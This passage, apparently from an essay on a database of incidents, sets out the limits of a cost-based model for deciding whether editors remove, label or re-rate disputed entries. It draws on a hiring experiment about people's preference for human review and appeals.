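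There is also a case for leaving the decision to a person. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports an experiment in which applicants choosing between hypothetical hiring systems were 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose one with human involvement than one run by AI alone. People named in an incident entry may well have the same preference.

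### Limits of the model

The costs are judgments, and some affect the thresholds more than others. If the cost of removing a true entry is 20 instead of 40, the threshold for removal drops only from 90% to 81%. But if readers treat "disputed" as a verdict, as the label experiments suggest they might, the cost of labelling a true claim could be 6 instead of 3, which would raise the threshold for labelling from 33% to 50%. Database maintainers who want better thresholds should therefore start by testing their labels on readers.

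Editors will rarely know p either. The 10% error rate is invented, and nobody has audited enough undisputed entries to replace it. Precision matters less here because labelling is the right choice across a wide range of values. An editor who can't tell whether p is 50% or 80% should label the entry in either case.

The model also includes only the costs of error. In the hiring experiment, applicants valued a right of appeal at every error rate they saw, from 10% to 30%, and didn't value it more as errors increased. They weren't told how well appeals worked, so some may have assumed they worked well. Still, people seem to want a hearing for reasons beyond the chance to correct a mistake, and dropping appeals from a database because they rarely changed anything would ignore those reasons.

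Finally, the three choices only suit an objector who wants less on the record. A mother may complain that an entry calls her son's injury "minor" when he spent a month in hospital. Removing the entry would not help her, so the editor has to choose between leaving the rating and raising it. If leaving a rating that is too mild does 15 units of harm and wrongly raising an accurate one does 10, the editor should raise it when the chance that it is too mild exceeds 40%.

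Her complaint may also be stronger evidence than a company's. If 10% of ratings are too mild, and families dispute 20% of those but only 1% of the accurate ones, a rating that a family disputes has a 69% chance of being too mild. Families may complain so rarely because they don't know the entry exists, so the editor should write to them when a company asks for a milder rating.
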